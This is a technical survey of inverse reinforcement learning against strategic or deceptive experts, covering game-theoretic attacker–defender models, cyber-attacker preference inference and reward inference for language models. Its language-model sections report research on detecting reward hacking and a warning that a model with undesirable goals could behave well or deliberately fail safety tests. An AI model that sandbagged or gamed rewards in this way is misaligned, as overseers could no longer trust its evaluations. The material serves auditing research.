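The guard-schedule example has one guard and two targets, worth 2 (X) and 1 (Y) to the attacker. This time, both players know these values and choose at the same time, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. In equilibrium, the defender guards X two-thirds of the time. The attacker chooses X only a third of the time, even though it is worth more, because the guard is usually there.

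If the attacker chooses X one-third of the time, a single-agent learner that treats the guard as part of the environment and uses the logistic choice rule with α = 1 would wrongly infer that X is worth −0.08. A learner that assumes an equilibrium can recover the correct value. If X is worth v times as much as Y, the attacker chooses X with probability 1/(1 + v) in equilibrium, so a rate of one-third gives v = 2.

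Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, extended this reasoning to games with many states, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. When the reward R depends only on the state, their conditions closely resemble Ng and Russell's:

(G − G_a)(I − γG)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a of player 1

(G − G_b)(I − γG)⁻¹R ≤ 0 for every action b of player 2

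G is the matrix of transition probabilities when both players follow their observed policies. G_a is the matrix when player 1 always takes action a and player 2 keeps to its policy, and G_b is the equivalent for player 2. The learner needs the transition function to calculate these matrices, and that function now has to cover every combination of the two players' actions.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simplified soccer game with 800 states. An observer watched the two players long enough to learn both policies completely, then inferred where the goals were and how likely each player was to score from each square. To choose among the many rewards that fit, the observer used a prior, which the researchers varied from vague to well informed.

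A new player then used the inferred rewards to compete against one of the original players, in a game with a different chance of losing the ball. With the vaguest prior, the new player lost every game that had a winner, while a player that moved at random won about a fifth of the time. The vague prior gave points for having the ball, so the new player may have had little reason to shoot. When the observer also knew that a shot's chance of success depended only on the shooter's position, the new player won about half its games, even if the rest of the prior was vague. Perfect knowledge of both policies was therefore much less useful without some knowledge of how the game worked.

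Real players make mistakes, which a strict equilibrium doesn't allow. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses a softer equilibrium that allows them. It models the agents as taking turns revising their actions, each favouring actions that do well against the others' current ones, until the overall pattern of actions stops changing. Because the method extends adversarial IRL, it also needs samples from an environment with the experts' dynamics. It learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, without further interaction with the experts.

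Even a perfectly observed equilibrium may reveal little about the players' rewards. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) give the example of two hunters who can each hunt a stag or a hare. If both always hunt the stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. The rewards for both hunting hares could be anything, including values that would make this a different game. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest assuming that players randomise a little, which makes the equilibrium unique and shows the observer more of each player's preferences. Their description of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour also contains the transition function.

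### Why a strategic expert breaks the equilibrium assumption

These methods assume an equilibrium in which the players already know each other's rewards, so the attacker has nothing to hide from the defender. The attacker also doesn't care what a third party might learn. The game is different when the defender is trying to discover the attacker's goal, because the attacker can benefit from keeping the defender uncertain.

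Suppose an attacker values either target X at 2 and target Y at 1, or the reverse, and the defender thinks each is equally likely. If the attacker will attack only once, it should choose the target it prefers. The guard is at the other target half the time, so the attacker gains 1 on average, compared with 0.67 if the defender had known its preference.

If there will be two attacks, an attacker that hits its preferred target first reveals its preference. It gains 1 from the first attack and 0.67 from the second, for a total of 1.67. If it instead chooses its first target by tossing a coin, it reveals nothing. Its average gain from the first attack falls to 0.75, but it gains 1 from the second, for a total of 1.75.

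An attacker that prefers X may therefore attack it 33%, 50% or 100% of the time, depending on what the defender knows and how many attacks remain. A learner that applied the formula 1/(1 + v) to these rates would correctly infer from the first that X is worth twice as much as Y, but would wrongly infer from the second that X is worth the same as Y, and from the third that X is worth nothing.

If the second attack counts for less than 75% as much as the first, the attacker does better by attacking its preferred target right away. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) recounts how the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that, in other games, a player with private information should sometimes reveal it gradually, through carefully chosen random actions.

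### Non-cooperative IRL

Zhang and colleagues built this kind of secrecy into IRL. Their model, non-cooperative IRL, is the hostile counterpart of cooperative IRL, in which the two players share a reward. It has the following parts:

⟨S, A, D, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, A the attacker's actions and D the defender's actions. The transition function T(s′|s,a,d) depends on both players' actions. Θ is a finite set of possible intents, and the reward R(s,a,d,s′;θ) depends on the attacker's true intent θ. The attacker receives R and the defender receives −R.

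The game begins with an initial state and an intent drawn at random from a distribution P₀ that both players know. Both see the state, but only the attacker sees the intent, which stays the same throughout. In each round, the players act at the same time and then see each other's actions and the new state. Neither sees any rewards during the game, because the rewards would reveal the intent.

Let b(θ) be the probability that someone who has watched the game would give to intent θ. After the attacker takes action a, this belief becomes:

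b′(θ) = π_A(a|s,θ) b(θ) / Σ_{θ′} π_A(a|s,θ′) b(θ′)

Here π_A(a|s,θ) is the probability that an attacker with intent θ would take action a in state s. An action is informative only if attackers with different intents would take it with different probabilities. If the attacker chooses its action by tossing a coin whatever its intent, for example, b′ equals b.

The transition function doesn't appear in this formula because it is the same for every intent and cancels out. It comes back in the value of the game, which Zhang and colleagues define recursively:

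v(s,b) = max over π_A, min over π_D, of E[ R(s,a,d,s′;θ) + γ v(s′,b′) ]

The expectation is over the intent, both players' actions and the next state. The attacker chooses a policy for each intent, which affects the immediate reward, the next state and the next belief. In the example with two attacks, the coin toss lowers the immediate reward by 0.25 but leads to a belief that is worth 0.33 more to the attacker. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from any guess at v, converges to the true value, and the solution gives the attacker's best strategy.

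### Why the defender needs a different calculation

The defender can't use the same formula to choose its own strategy, because updating the belief requires π_A, the attacker's strategy. Suppose the defender sees an attack on X. If attackers always hit the target they prefer first, this one certainly prefers X. If they choose at random, regardless of preference, the defender learns nothing about this one's preference. If they always bluff by hitting the less valuable target first, this one certainly prefers Y. The defender could work out which strategy is best for the attacker, but the attacker may not follow it.

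Guessing correctly may not be enough either. Suppose the defender expects a coin toss, so it still thinks the two intents are equally likely after the first attack and again splits its guard evenly between X and Y, as seems reasonable. An attacker that prefers X and knows the defender will do this can attack X twice and gain 2, more than the 1.75 it would get by hiding its preference.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with a method from game theory called the dual game. In this imaginary game, the attacker chooses its own intent, and the defender keeps one number for each intent instead of a probability. If ζ(θ) is the number for intent θ, an attacker that chooses this intent receives ζ(θ) in addition to its usual rewards. The value of the dual game is:

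w(s,ζ) = min over π_D and ξ, max over a and θ, of ζ(θ) + E[ R(s,a,d,s′;θ) + γ ( w(s′,ξ) − ξ(θ) ) ]

The defender chooses ξ, a new set of numbers for each action the attacker might take and each state that might follow. The formula doesn't include a belief or an attacker strategy because the defender prepares for the worst combination of action and intent.

The numbers work like a budget. In the example, the defender wants to hold both possible attackers to 1.75 over two attacks, so it starts with ζ = −1.75 for each. It splits its guard evenly in the first round and sees an attack on X:

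| | Attacker that prefers X | Attacker that prefers Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit for both rounds | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Average gain from attacking X in the first round | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Limit for the second round | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The defender now has to limit the gain to 0.75 for an attacker that prefers X and to 1.25 for one that prefers Y. It can do both only by guarding X 62.5% of the time. An attacker that prefers X then gains at most 2 × 0.375 = 0.75, and one that prefers Y gains at most 2 × 0.625 = 1.25. If the first attack had been on Y, the defender would have guarded Y 62.5% of the time.

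The defender has therefore limited the attacker to 1.75 without working out what the attacker wants. It only needed to see which target the attacker chose and know what each kind of attacker gains on average from that choice. Similarly, *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) notes that the informed player, here the attacker, can compute its own equilibrium strategy without knowing its opponent's.

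In larger games, neither player can solve these formulas exactly, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and budgets. Zhang and colleagues instead solve them at a limited set of points, using a linear program for each, and interpolate between those points.

### The attack-graph experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by simulating attacks on computer networks. They represented each network as a graph in which a node is a condition, such as control of a particular machine, and an edge is an exploit that leads from one condition to another. In each round, the attacker chose exploits to attempt and the defender chose exploits to block. An unblocked exploit succeeded 80% of the time. The attacker's intent determined how much the attacker valued each node.

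The researchers generated 20 random graphs of each size from 6 to 10 nodes, which gave games with 8 to 64 states. The attacker could have any of ten intents. They compared a defender using non-cooperative IRL with one using multi-agent IRL. The multi-agent IRL defender inferred an intent from old attack data and then played the equilibrium strategy for that intent throughout, although the attacker it faced generally had a different one.

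Attackers gained less on average from the defender that used non-cooperative IRL. This is perhaps surprising, because a defender that learns during the game gives the attacker a reason to deceive it. Zhang and colleagues believe the defender benefits because the attacker "can only deceive for so long" and must eventually reveal its intent by pursuing it. The example with two attacks fits this explanation, since the attacker hides its preference in the first round only so it can act on that preference in the second.

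However, the experiment doesn't show how much the defender gained from allowing for deception. The multi-agent IRL defender was usually wrong about the attacker's intent and never corrected itself, so almost any defender that adapted sensibly might have beaten it. A more informative comparison would have been a defender that updated its beliefs but assumed the attacker was honest.

In a small example from the same paper, a thief can visit a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds, and a guard can watch one of them. The thief's old record suggests that it prefers the gallery, but it now values the museum at 2/3 and the gallery at 1/3. The thief gets half the usual value if the guard is in the same place. A guard that relies on the record watches the gallery both times and loses 4/3. A guard that adapts tosses a coin to choose where to watch in the first round, sees the thief go to the museum,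 and watches the museum in the second, losing 5/6 on average.

But this thief doesn't try to deceive the guard. If it visited the gallery first, it would gain 1/4 on average. The guard would conclude that the thief preferred the gallery and go there in the second round, leaving the thief to take 2/3 from the museum. The thief's total would be 11/12, which is more than 5/6. The guard would still do better than if it had relied on the record, but it would lose something by assuming that the thief's first move showed its true preference. The dual game is designed to prevent this kind of loss.

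### What both players must already know

Non-cooperative IRL drops the assumption that the expert helps, or even that it behaves naturally. In return, it requires a lot of shared knowledge:

- **The transition function.** Both players know how likely every combination of actions is to lead to each state. In the experiment, this meant knowing the whole attack graph and the 80% success rate.
- **The possible intents.** The defender has a finite list that includes the true one, and knows exactly what each outcome is worth under every intent on it.
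- **The prior.** Both players start with the same probabilities for the intents, and each knows that the other does.
- **Opposed rewards.** Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses.

The players also see every state and action, which rules out occlusion.

In the dual game, the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's strategy, but it still needs every item on this list. It uses the prior to choose its initial budgets, and the transition function and the rewards to update them. Suppose the guard at X fails to stop half the attacks there, and the attacker knows this but the defender doesn't. An attacker that prefers X could then attack it twice and gain 2.875 on average, although the defender believes it has limited the attacker to 1.75.

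A similar problem arises if the defender has not considered the attacker's true intent. If the attacker valued X at 4, it could attack X twice and gain 3.5, and the defender would have no budget for this kind of attacker.

Work on pursuit and evasion has similar requirements. Games in which one player has a secret target and both move continuously are closely related to non-cooperative IRL. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) also uses a dual game for the uninformed player, and it gives both players full knowledge of the dynamics, the possible payoffs and the prior.

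The assumption that rewards are exactly opposed is probably the easiest of these to question. A thief may value a stolen painting at much less than its owner does, and both may prefer a quiet theft to a violent one. The defender can protect itself by assuming the worst when rewards are exactly opposed, but if interests partly overlap, this may sacrifice reward needlessly by guarding against some harm that the attacker does not want to cause.

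### When interests are neither shared nor opposed

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* allows any relationship between the learner and the expert. The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner interacts with the expert and looks for the reward for the expert that makes the recorded actions most likely. In the outer loop, the learner adjusts a model of its own reward, which changes the joint policy it calculates for both players, and keeps the changes that improve its actual results.

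One test used a network with eight machines and 256 states. The defender's average score was −17.4, close to the −17.0 it got when it knew both players' true rewards. A defender that assumed the attacker shared its goals scored −21.7.

The attacker in this test made no attempt to hide its goal. It chose its learned best action 60% of the time and its second-best 40% of the time. The paper assumes throughout that the expert acts on its true reward, so the learner can treat its behaviour as evidence of that reward. Another test used a game called physical deception, in which two agents try to keep an adversary from finding a target. But the two deceivers played the learner and the adversary played the expert, so the learner never had to infer the goal of an agent that was deceiving it.

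The theory also suits cooperation better than conflict. The formulas behind the algorithm treat the two players as jointly favouring actions with a high combined reward. If their rewards were exactly opposed, the sum would always be zero and the formulas would predict random play. The experiments avoided this problem by calculating the policies with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

That step again needs samples from an environment that behaves like the real one. The learner must also see every state and action, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Interactive IRL relaxes the assumption of opposed rewards but, unlike non-cooperative IRL, does not protect against deception.

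### Can a method drop both assumptions?

An ideal method for learning from a hostile expert would work without the expert's cooperation and without knowledge of its dynamics. No published method appears to meet both conditions, but one may exist under another name, because relevant work is spread across machine learning, control theory and economics.

Several methods address part of this problem. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, the learner doesn't know the expert's dynamics, but the expert willingly provides demonstrations. Pattanayak and colleagues study an expert that hides its strategy by responding suboptimally, but they leave for future work the game in which the observer knows the expert is doing this.

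*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) drops the assumption of a shared prior. Its two players have opposed rewards and private information, and neither knows how likely each combination of private information is. But each episode consists of a single choice by each player, with no later states, so the method, like revealed preference, doesn't need a transition function.

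Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) drop the equilibrium assumption in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. In their model, a mediator wants to influence a group of agents whose preferences it doesn't know. It offers them payments that depend on what happens, and infers from the changes in their behaviour how much they value one outcome over another. The number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. In games with several stages, the number also rises steeply if some relevant situations are hard to reach.

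The mediator has to know the form of the game, including the available moves and where they lead, and be able to pay the agents, which few defenders could do with an attacker. It also assumes that the agents have no regret, meaning that in the long run none of them does noticeably worse than it would have with the best single strategy in hindsight. This rules out patient deception. In the example with two attacks, the attacker gets 0.25 less in the first round by tossing a coin than by going straight for its preferred target. An agent that kept accepting this loss every round to protect its secret would build up a lot of regret.

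One possible way forward is to treat the expert's abilities as part of its secret. Non-cooperative IRL gives every attacker the same transition function, whatever its intent. If each type of attacker had its own function T_θ, the transition probabilities would no longer cancel out of the belief update:

b′(θ) ∝ π_A(a|s,θ) T_θ(s′|s,a,d) b(θ)

The defender could then learn from whether an attack succeeds as well as from which target the attacker chooses. For instance, if skilled attackers succeed at target X 90% of the time and unskilled ones 30%, each success would triple the odds that the attacker is skilled, provided both kinds choose X equally often. The defender would need a list of possible transition functions that includes the true one, but wouldn't need to know which one it is.

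A strategic attacker could also manipulate the evidence of its abilities. It might fail on purpose, or save its best tool for a more important attack. The defender would then have to consider fake weakness as well as fake preferences, and prepare for more combinations of goals and abilities.

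## Where can inverse reinforcement learning be applied to uncooperative agents?

Shinde and Doshi (2025) apply inverse reinforcement learning to cyber attackers in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using logs from the defender's machines to infer what attackers prefer. An attacker can hide its aims and save its best tools, but it still has to run programs on those machines, which log the activity. The defender therefore has a much better record of the attacker's behavior than an intruder watching from behind a pillar has of a patrol robot's.

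### Cyber attackers

Shinde and Doshi analysed six attacks from a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which red teams (security specialists acting as attackers) broke into monitored computers. Four of the attacks were on a computer running the FreeBSD operating system and two were on one running Linux.

An audit log records low-level events, such as a program reading a file, and the events of a break-in are mixed with many ordinary ones. Shinde and Doshi link the events in a provenance graph, where each node is a program, file or network connection and each edge shows information passing between two of them at a particular time. Starting from a known sign of the attack, they trace the graph back to where the attacker got in, then forward to everything the attacker affected. They also treat anything that receives data from an untrusted source as untrusted, which helps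 exclude innocent activity.

They then search the graph for small patterns that represent the attacker's actions, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. For example, a privileged process that runs an untrusted file counts as privilege escalation (gaining more control over the machine). In the largest graph, this reduces 469,094 recorded interactions to 17 actions. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), a paper on detecting agents without labelled data, points out that IRL needs such preprocessing, which limits it to settings with plenty of data and clearly identifiable behaviour.

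The states and transitions are much simpler than the logs. A state records whether the attacker is active on the machine, has full ("root") rather than ordinary privileges, has left traces, and has contacted its command server. If each has two values, there are 16 states. With eight actions, T has 2,048 entries, compared with 640,000 for the corridor.

Shinde and Doshi wrote this transition function by hand. Most of it follows from what the actions mean, since downloading a tool leaves a trace and exiting ends the attacker's presence. The exception is privilege escalation, which can fail. They don't report the failure rate, and in the earlier example a wrong success rate reversed the ranking of the two targets.

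The failure rate probably matters little here, because the reward features describe the attacker's actions and none depends on whether an attempt to escalate privileges succeeds. Downloading a tool counts towards "discoverability", contacting a command server towards "attributability", escalating privileges towards "impact", and deleting evidence towards "evasion". Breaking in with root privileges from the start counts as "sophistication", and copying out sensitive data counts towards "duration".

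The main method was a version of Bayesian IRL that returns the single most probable reward. The table shows which group of features it gave the highest weights in each attack.

| Attack | Actions found | Features with the highest weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FreeBSD 1 | 18 | Attributability, evasion, discoverability, impact, sophistication |
| FreeBSD 2 | 7 | Attributability, discoverability |
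| FreeBSD 3 | 55 | Attributability, impact, evasion, discoverability |
| FreeBSD 4 | 17 | Attributability, discoverability, impact |
| Linux 1 | 12 | Attributability, discoverability, impact |
| Linux 2 | 11 | Evasion, discoverability, attributability, impact |

### How far to trust the attackers' inferred preferences

Nobody had asked the red teams what they preferred, so Shinde and Doshi checked the results indirectly. They ran a second, model-free IRL method and compared how the two methods ranked the six features. The rank correlation was 0.94 for four attacks, 0.82 for another and 0.77 for the last. Only the 0.77 correlation was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods used the same recorded actions and features, and any mistakes in those would affect both.

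Shinde and Doshi also compared the results with the storyline of each attack, which they took from the logs and from reports written after the exercises. In five attacks, the top group contained exactly the features they had assigned to the storyline. In FreeBSD 1, it also contained evasion, which they had not assigned, although that attacker did delete evidence. But each feature stands for an action, so a list of the actions in the log would have matched the storylines about as well as IRL did.

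The weights also don't distinguish what an attacker wanted from what it could do. The FreeBSD 2 attacker never escalated its privileges or deleted its files, and the Bayesian method gave impact and evasion negative weights. The attacker may have wanted more control and been unable to get it. In FreeBSD 3, the attacker tried and failed to inject code into other programs. The target machines in these exercises sometimes crashed during such attempts. The pattern for privilege escalation matches a privileged process already running an untrusted file, so it may miss failed attempts.

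A high weight on attributability is also hard to take literally. An attacker presumably contacts its command server to get instructions, not to be identifiable. Data copying is the only feature that represents something an attacker would break in to get, and none of these attackers copied data. The learner therefore assigns the value of the final goal to the steps leading to it.

Shinde and Doshi suggest that preferences change less than tools do, so the weights could serve as a signature for identifying attackers. Their experiment didn't test this on repeated attacks by known attackers, and some details of the data count against it. FreeBSD 2, 3 and 4 all contacted the same two command servers, and the two Linux attacks also shared a server, which suggests that the same people may have been involved. Yet evasion is in the top group for FreeBSD 3 and Linux 2 but not for the other three. A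 strategic attacker could also copy another attacker's habits to shift the blame.

The study is therefore more convincing as a way to summarise an attacker's behaviour than as evidence of the attacker's goals. Shinde and Doshi propose using the preferences to simulate how the same attacker would behave on other machines. That would require a transition function for each machine, including realistic success rates.

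### Traffic, patrols and radar

Road traffic is an easier case because a map supplies the transition function and most drivers have no reason to mislead an observer. The taxi experiments in Pittsburgh support predictions about routes on the same roads, but they don't establish why drivers chose those routes. The predictions could fail if drivers knew about a closure that was missing from the map. A map is also not enough to model merging onto a motorway, where the result of a move depends on other drivers.

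An observer of robot patrols can get only the intended moves from a floor plan and has to estimate how often they succeed. In Bogert's simulations, such estimates helped an intruder get past the robots, but they could be wrong if the parts of the route the observer couldn't see had their own hazards, such as an oily floor.

A drone operator probing a radar can predict some of the radar's responses without knowing its transition function. The predictions could fail if the operator has misunderstood what limits the radar, or if the radar is masking its responses.

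### Language models that only write text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness is in the policy, which is the model's choice of tokens. An observer therefore knows the transition function exactly, but is uncertain about the decision rule that connects a reward to the model's choices.

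Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate reward model, trained on people's comparisons of responses, scores what the language model writes. Training favours responses with high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its earlier version. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the policy that this training would produce if it worked perfectly:

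π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a whole response, π₀ is the earlier model and π_E is the trained one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward:

R(x,y) = β log [π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

T doesn't appear because the whole response counts as one action. The reward depends on how much more likely training made each response. With β = 0.1, for example, if training made one response to a prompt ten times as likely and didn't change the probability of another, the first response's reward is 0.23 higher. The last term depends only on the prompt, so an observer can't use the formula to compare rewards across prompts.

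The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. If training stopped early, the change in the model's behaviour reflects the training procedure as well as the reward. And the observer needs responses from the pre-RLHF model. The developer has these, but someone studying a rival's closed model usually doesn't.

Beigi and colleagues tested the approach on a model with seven billion parameters, using five known reward models as the true rewards. For each prompt, they gave the learner one response from the trained model and several from the earlier model, and trained it to score the trained model's response highest. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, a separate language model preferred the new models' responses to the originals' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean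 no preference.

They also used the reconstructed rewards to look for reward hacking, where a model earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, such as padding its answers. They broke each reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in known examples of hacking. This method detected hacked responses better than the simpler checks they tried. But it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

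An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), is less convincing about how much behaviour reveals. It applied maximum-margin IRL to models with 70 million and 410 million parameters after RLHF against toxic language. The inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. However, the training sentences came from a public dataset that already labelled them as toxic or non-toxic, so the learner could have learned to recognise toxicity without much help from the models' behaviour. RLHF also barely reduced the larger model's probability of producing toxic text, from 23.7% to 22.2%.

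Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many rewards fitted about equally well. Some mostly penalised toxic sentences, while others mostly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers see this variety as useful because a developer can choose between the rewards, but an auditor who wants to know what a particular model learned still has to find out which reward is right.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over rewards. For each model they tested, with up to eight billion parameters, they compared responses from before and after RLHF and updated the distribution in five rounds. They then trained new models on the distribution's average reward. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words partly by writing repetitive or broken text. Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell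 about as much as it did with the true reward.

Bou and colleagues take the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the reward has become less ambiguous, but such a distribution tends to narrow as data accumulate even if the learner's assumptions are wrong. This happened to the defender who became almost certain of the wrong target. Training a new model on the inferred reward is a better test, because it can expose a reward that fits the data but leads to bad behaviour.

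Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of responses that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They require the reward to separate these pairs by a larger margin, and prove that this narrows the set of possible rewards. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because multiplying a reward by a large enough number can widen every correct margin without changing any preference. The experiments are stronger evidence, since models trained on the resulting rewards became less toxic than those trained on rewards from standard IRL.

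The researchers in all four studies had access to the model before RLHF and knew roughly what the training had rewarded. The models were also small by current standards and had no apparent reason to hide anything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system with undesirable goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that served its goals. Such a system would be a strategic expert, and perfect knowledge of how tokens join together would not prevent it from deceiving observers.

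An outsider can still probe a closed model by changing its prompts. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) estimates the utility of an off-the-shelf model that classifies hate speech. It applies the revealed-preference test for experts with hidden observations, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends treating them as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

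### Language models that act

The dynamics become uncertain again when a language model uses tools. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024), an outside environment executes the model's text as a command and returns the next state. For example, the model chooses the words of a database query but not the result. If it is negotiating with another agent, the next state also depends on that agent's policy.

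A developer can often solve part of this problem by running an exact copy of the model with the same tools in a test environment. Physical wear doesn't change the copy's dynamics, as worn wheels can change a patrol robot's. An outsider who sees only a rival's deployed agent can't run such a copy, and a test environment may not reproduce everything the agent will meet.

An agent's decision rule can be hard to model even when researchers know every transition. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model with about 20 billion parameters navigate a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They inferred a value for each state from 3,194 decisions, assuming that the model tended to choose moves leading to higher-valued states.

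This predicted 45% of the language model's moves in states held back for testing when the model reasoned before acting, and 29% when it had to answer immediately. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25%. The same method predicted an optimal planner's moves considerably better, which suggests that the poor predictions were partly due to how the language model chose its moves.

In three cases, the language model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to move into the wall anyway. It stayed where it was, so an observer could mistake the error for a preference for staying put. Okcu and colleagues note that their measurements alone don't identify the cause of each failure. Their method also uses the language model's internal activations, which an outside observer wouldn't have.

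Arghal and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the same model. They put a key in a grid with no door, so collecting it served no purpose. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. An observer could conclude that the model values keys, but the model may have believed that it needed the key, or the key may have distracted it.

In theory, an observer that can design environments could identify an agent's goal by experiment. Arghal and colleagues list the conditions: the observer sees everything, and the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language model agents.

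Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the system has done so far, but they would lead it to choose different treatments for the new patients. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the system's preference could be anywhere from 0.8 in favour of one treatment to 0.4 in favour of the other, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

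### Matching the method to the observer's position

The table lists what an observer can hope to conclude from different starting points. A developer with a copy of its own language model has an equivalent body, while a customer who can only send the model prompts has the power to probe. Some observers have more than one of these advantages. For example, a defender may know how its network works and be able to change it. Except where the table mentions hidden aims, the conclusions assume that the expert isn't choosing its behaviour to mislead the observer.

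| What the observer knows or can do | Usable methods | Strongest conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared physics, such as a road map or the rules of text generation | Maximum entropy or Bayesian IRL with the transition function supplied | A set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and useful predictions in similar conditions if the expert understands the physics |
| An equivalent body to experiment with | Model-free IRL, using transitions from that body | A reward that explains the behaviour, and that may still apply in changed surroundings if it depends only on states |
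| The power to probe | Revealed-preference tests, or IRL under several known transition functions | Whether any utility fits and which options the expert prefers, or the whole reward up to a constant if the transition functions differ enough |
| A known game | Multi-agent IRL, or non-cooperative IRL if the expert hides its aims | Rewards consistent with an equilibrium, or a limit on the defender's losses even if the expert's goal remains unknown |
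| Passive watching only | Joint estimation of the reward and dynamics, with prior knowledge to restrict the candidates | A range of rewards, each tied to an assumption about the dynamics, and predictions that may fail when conditions change |
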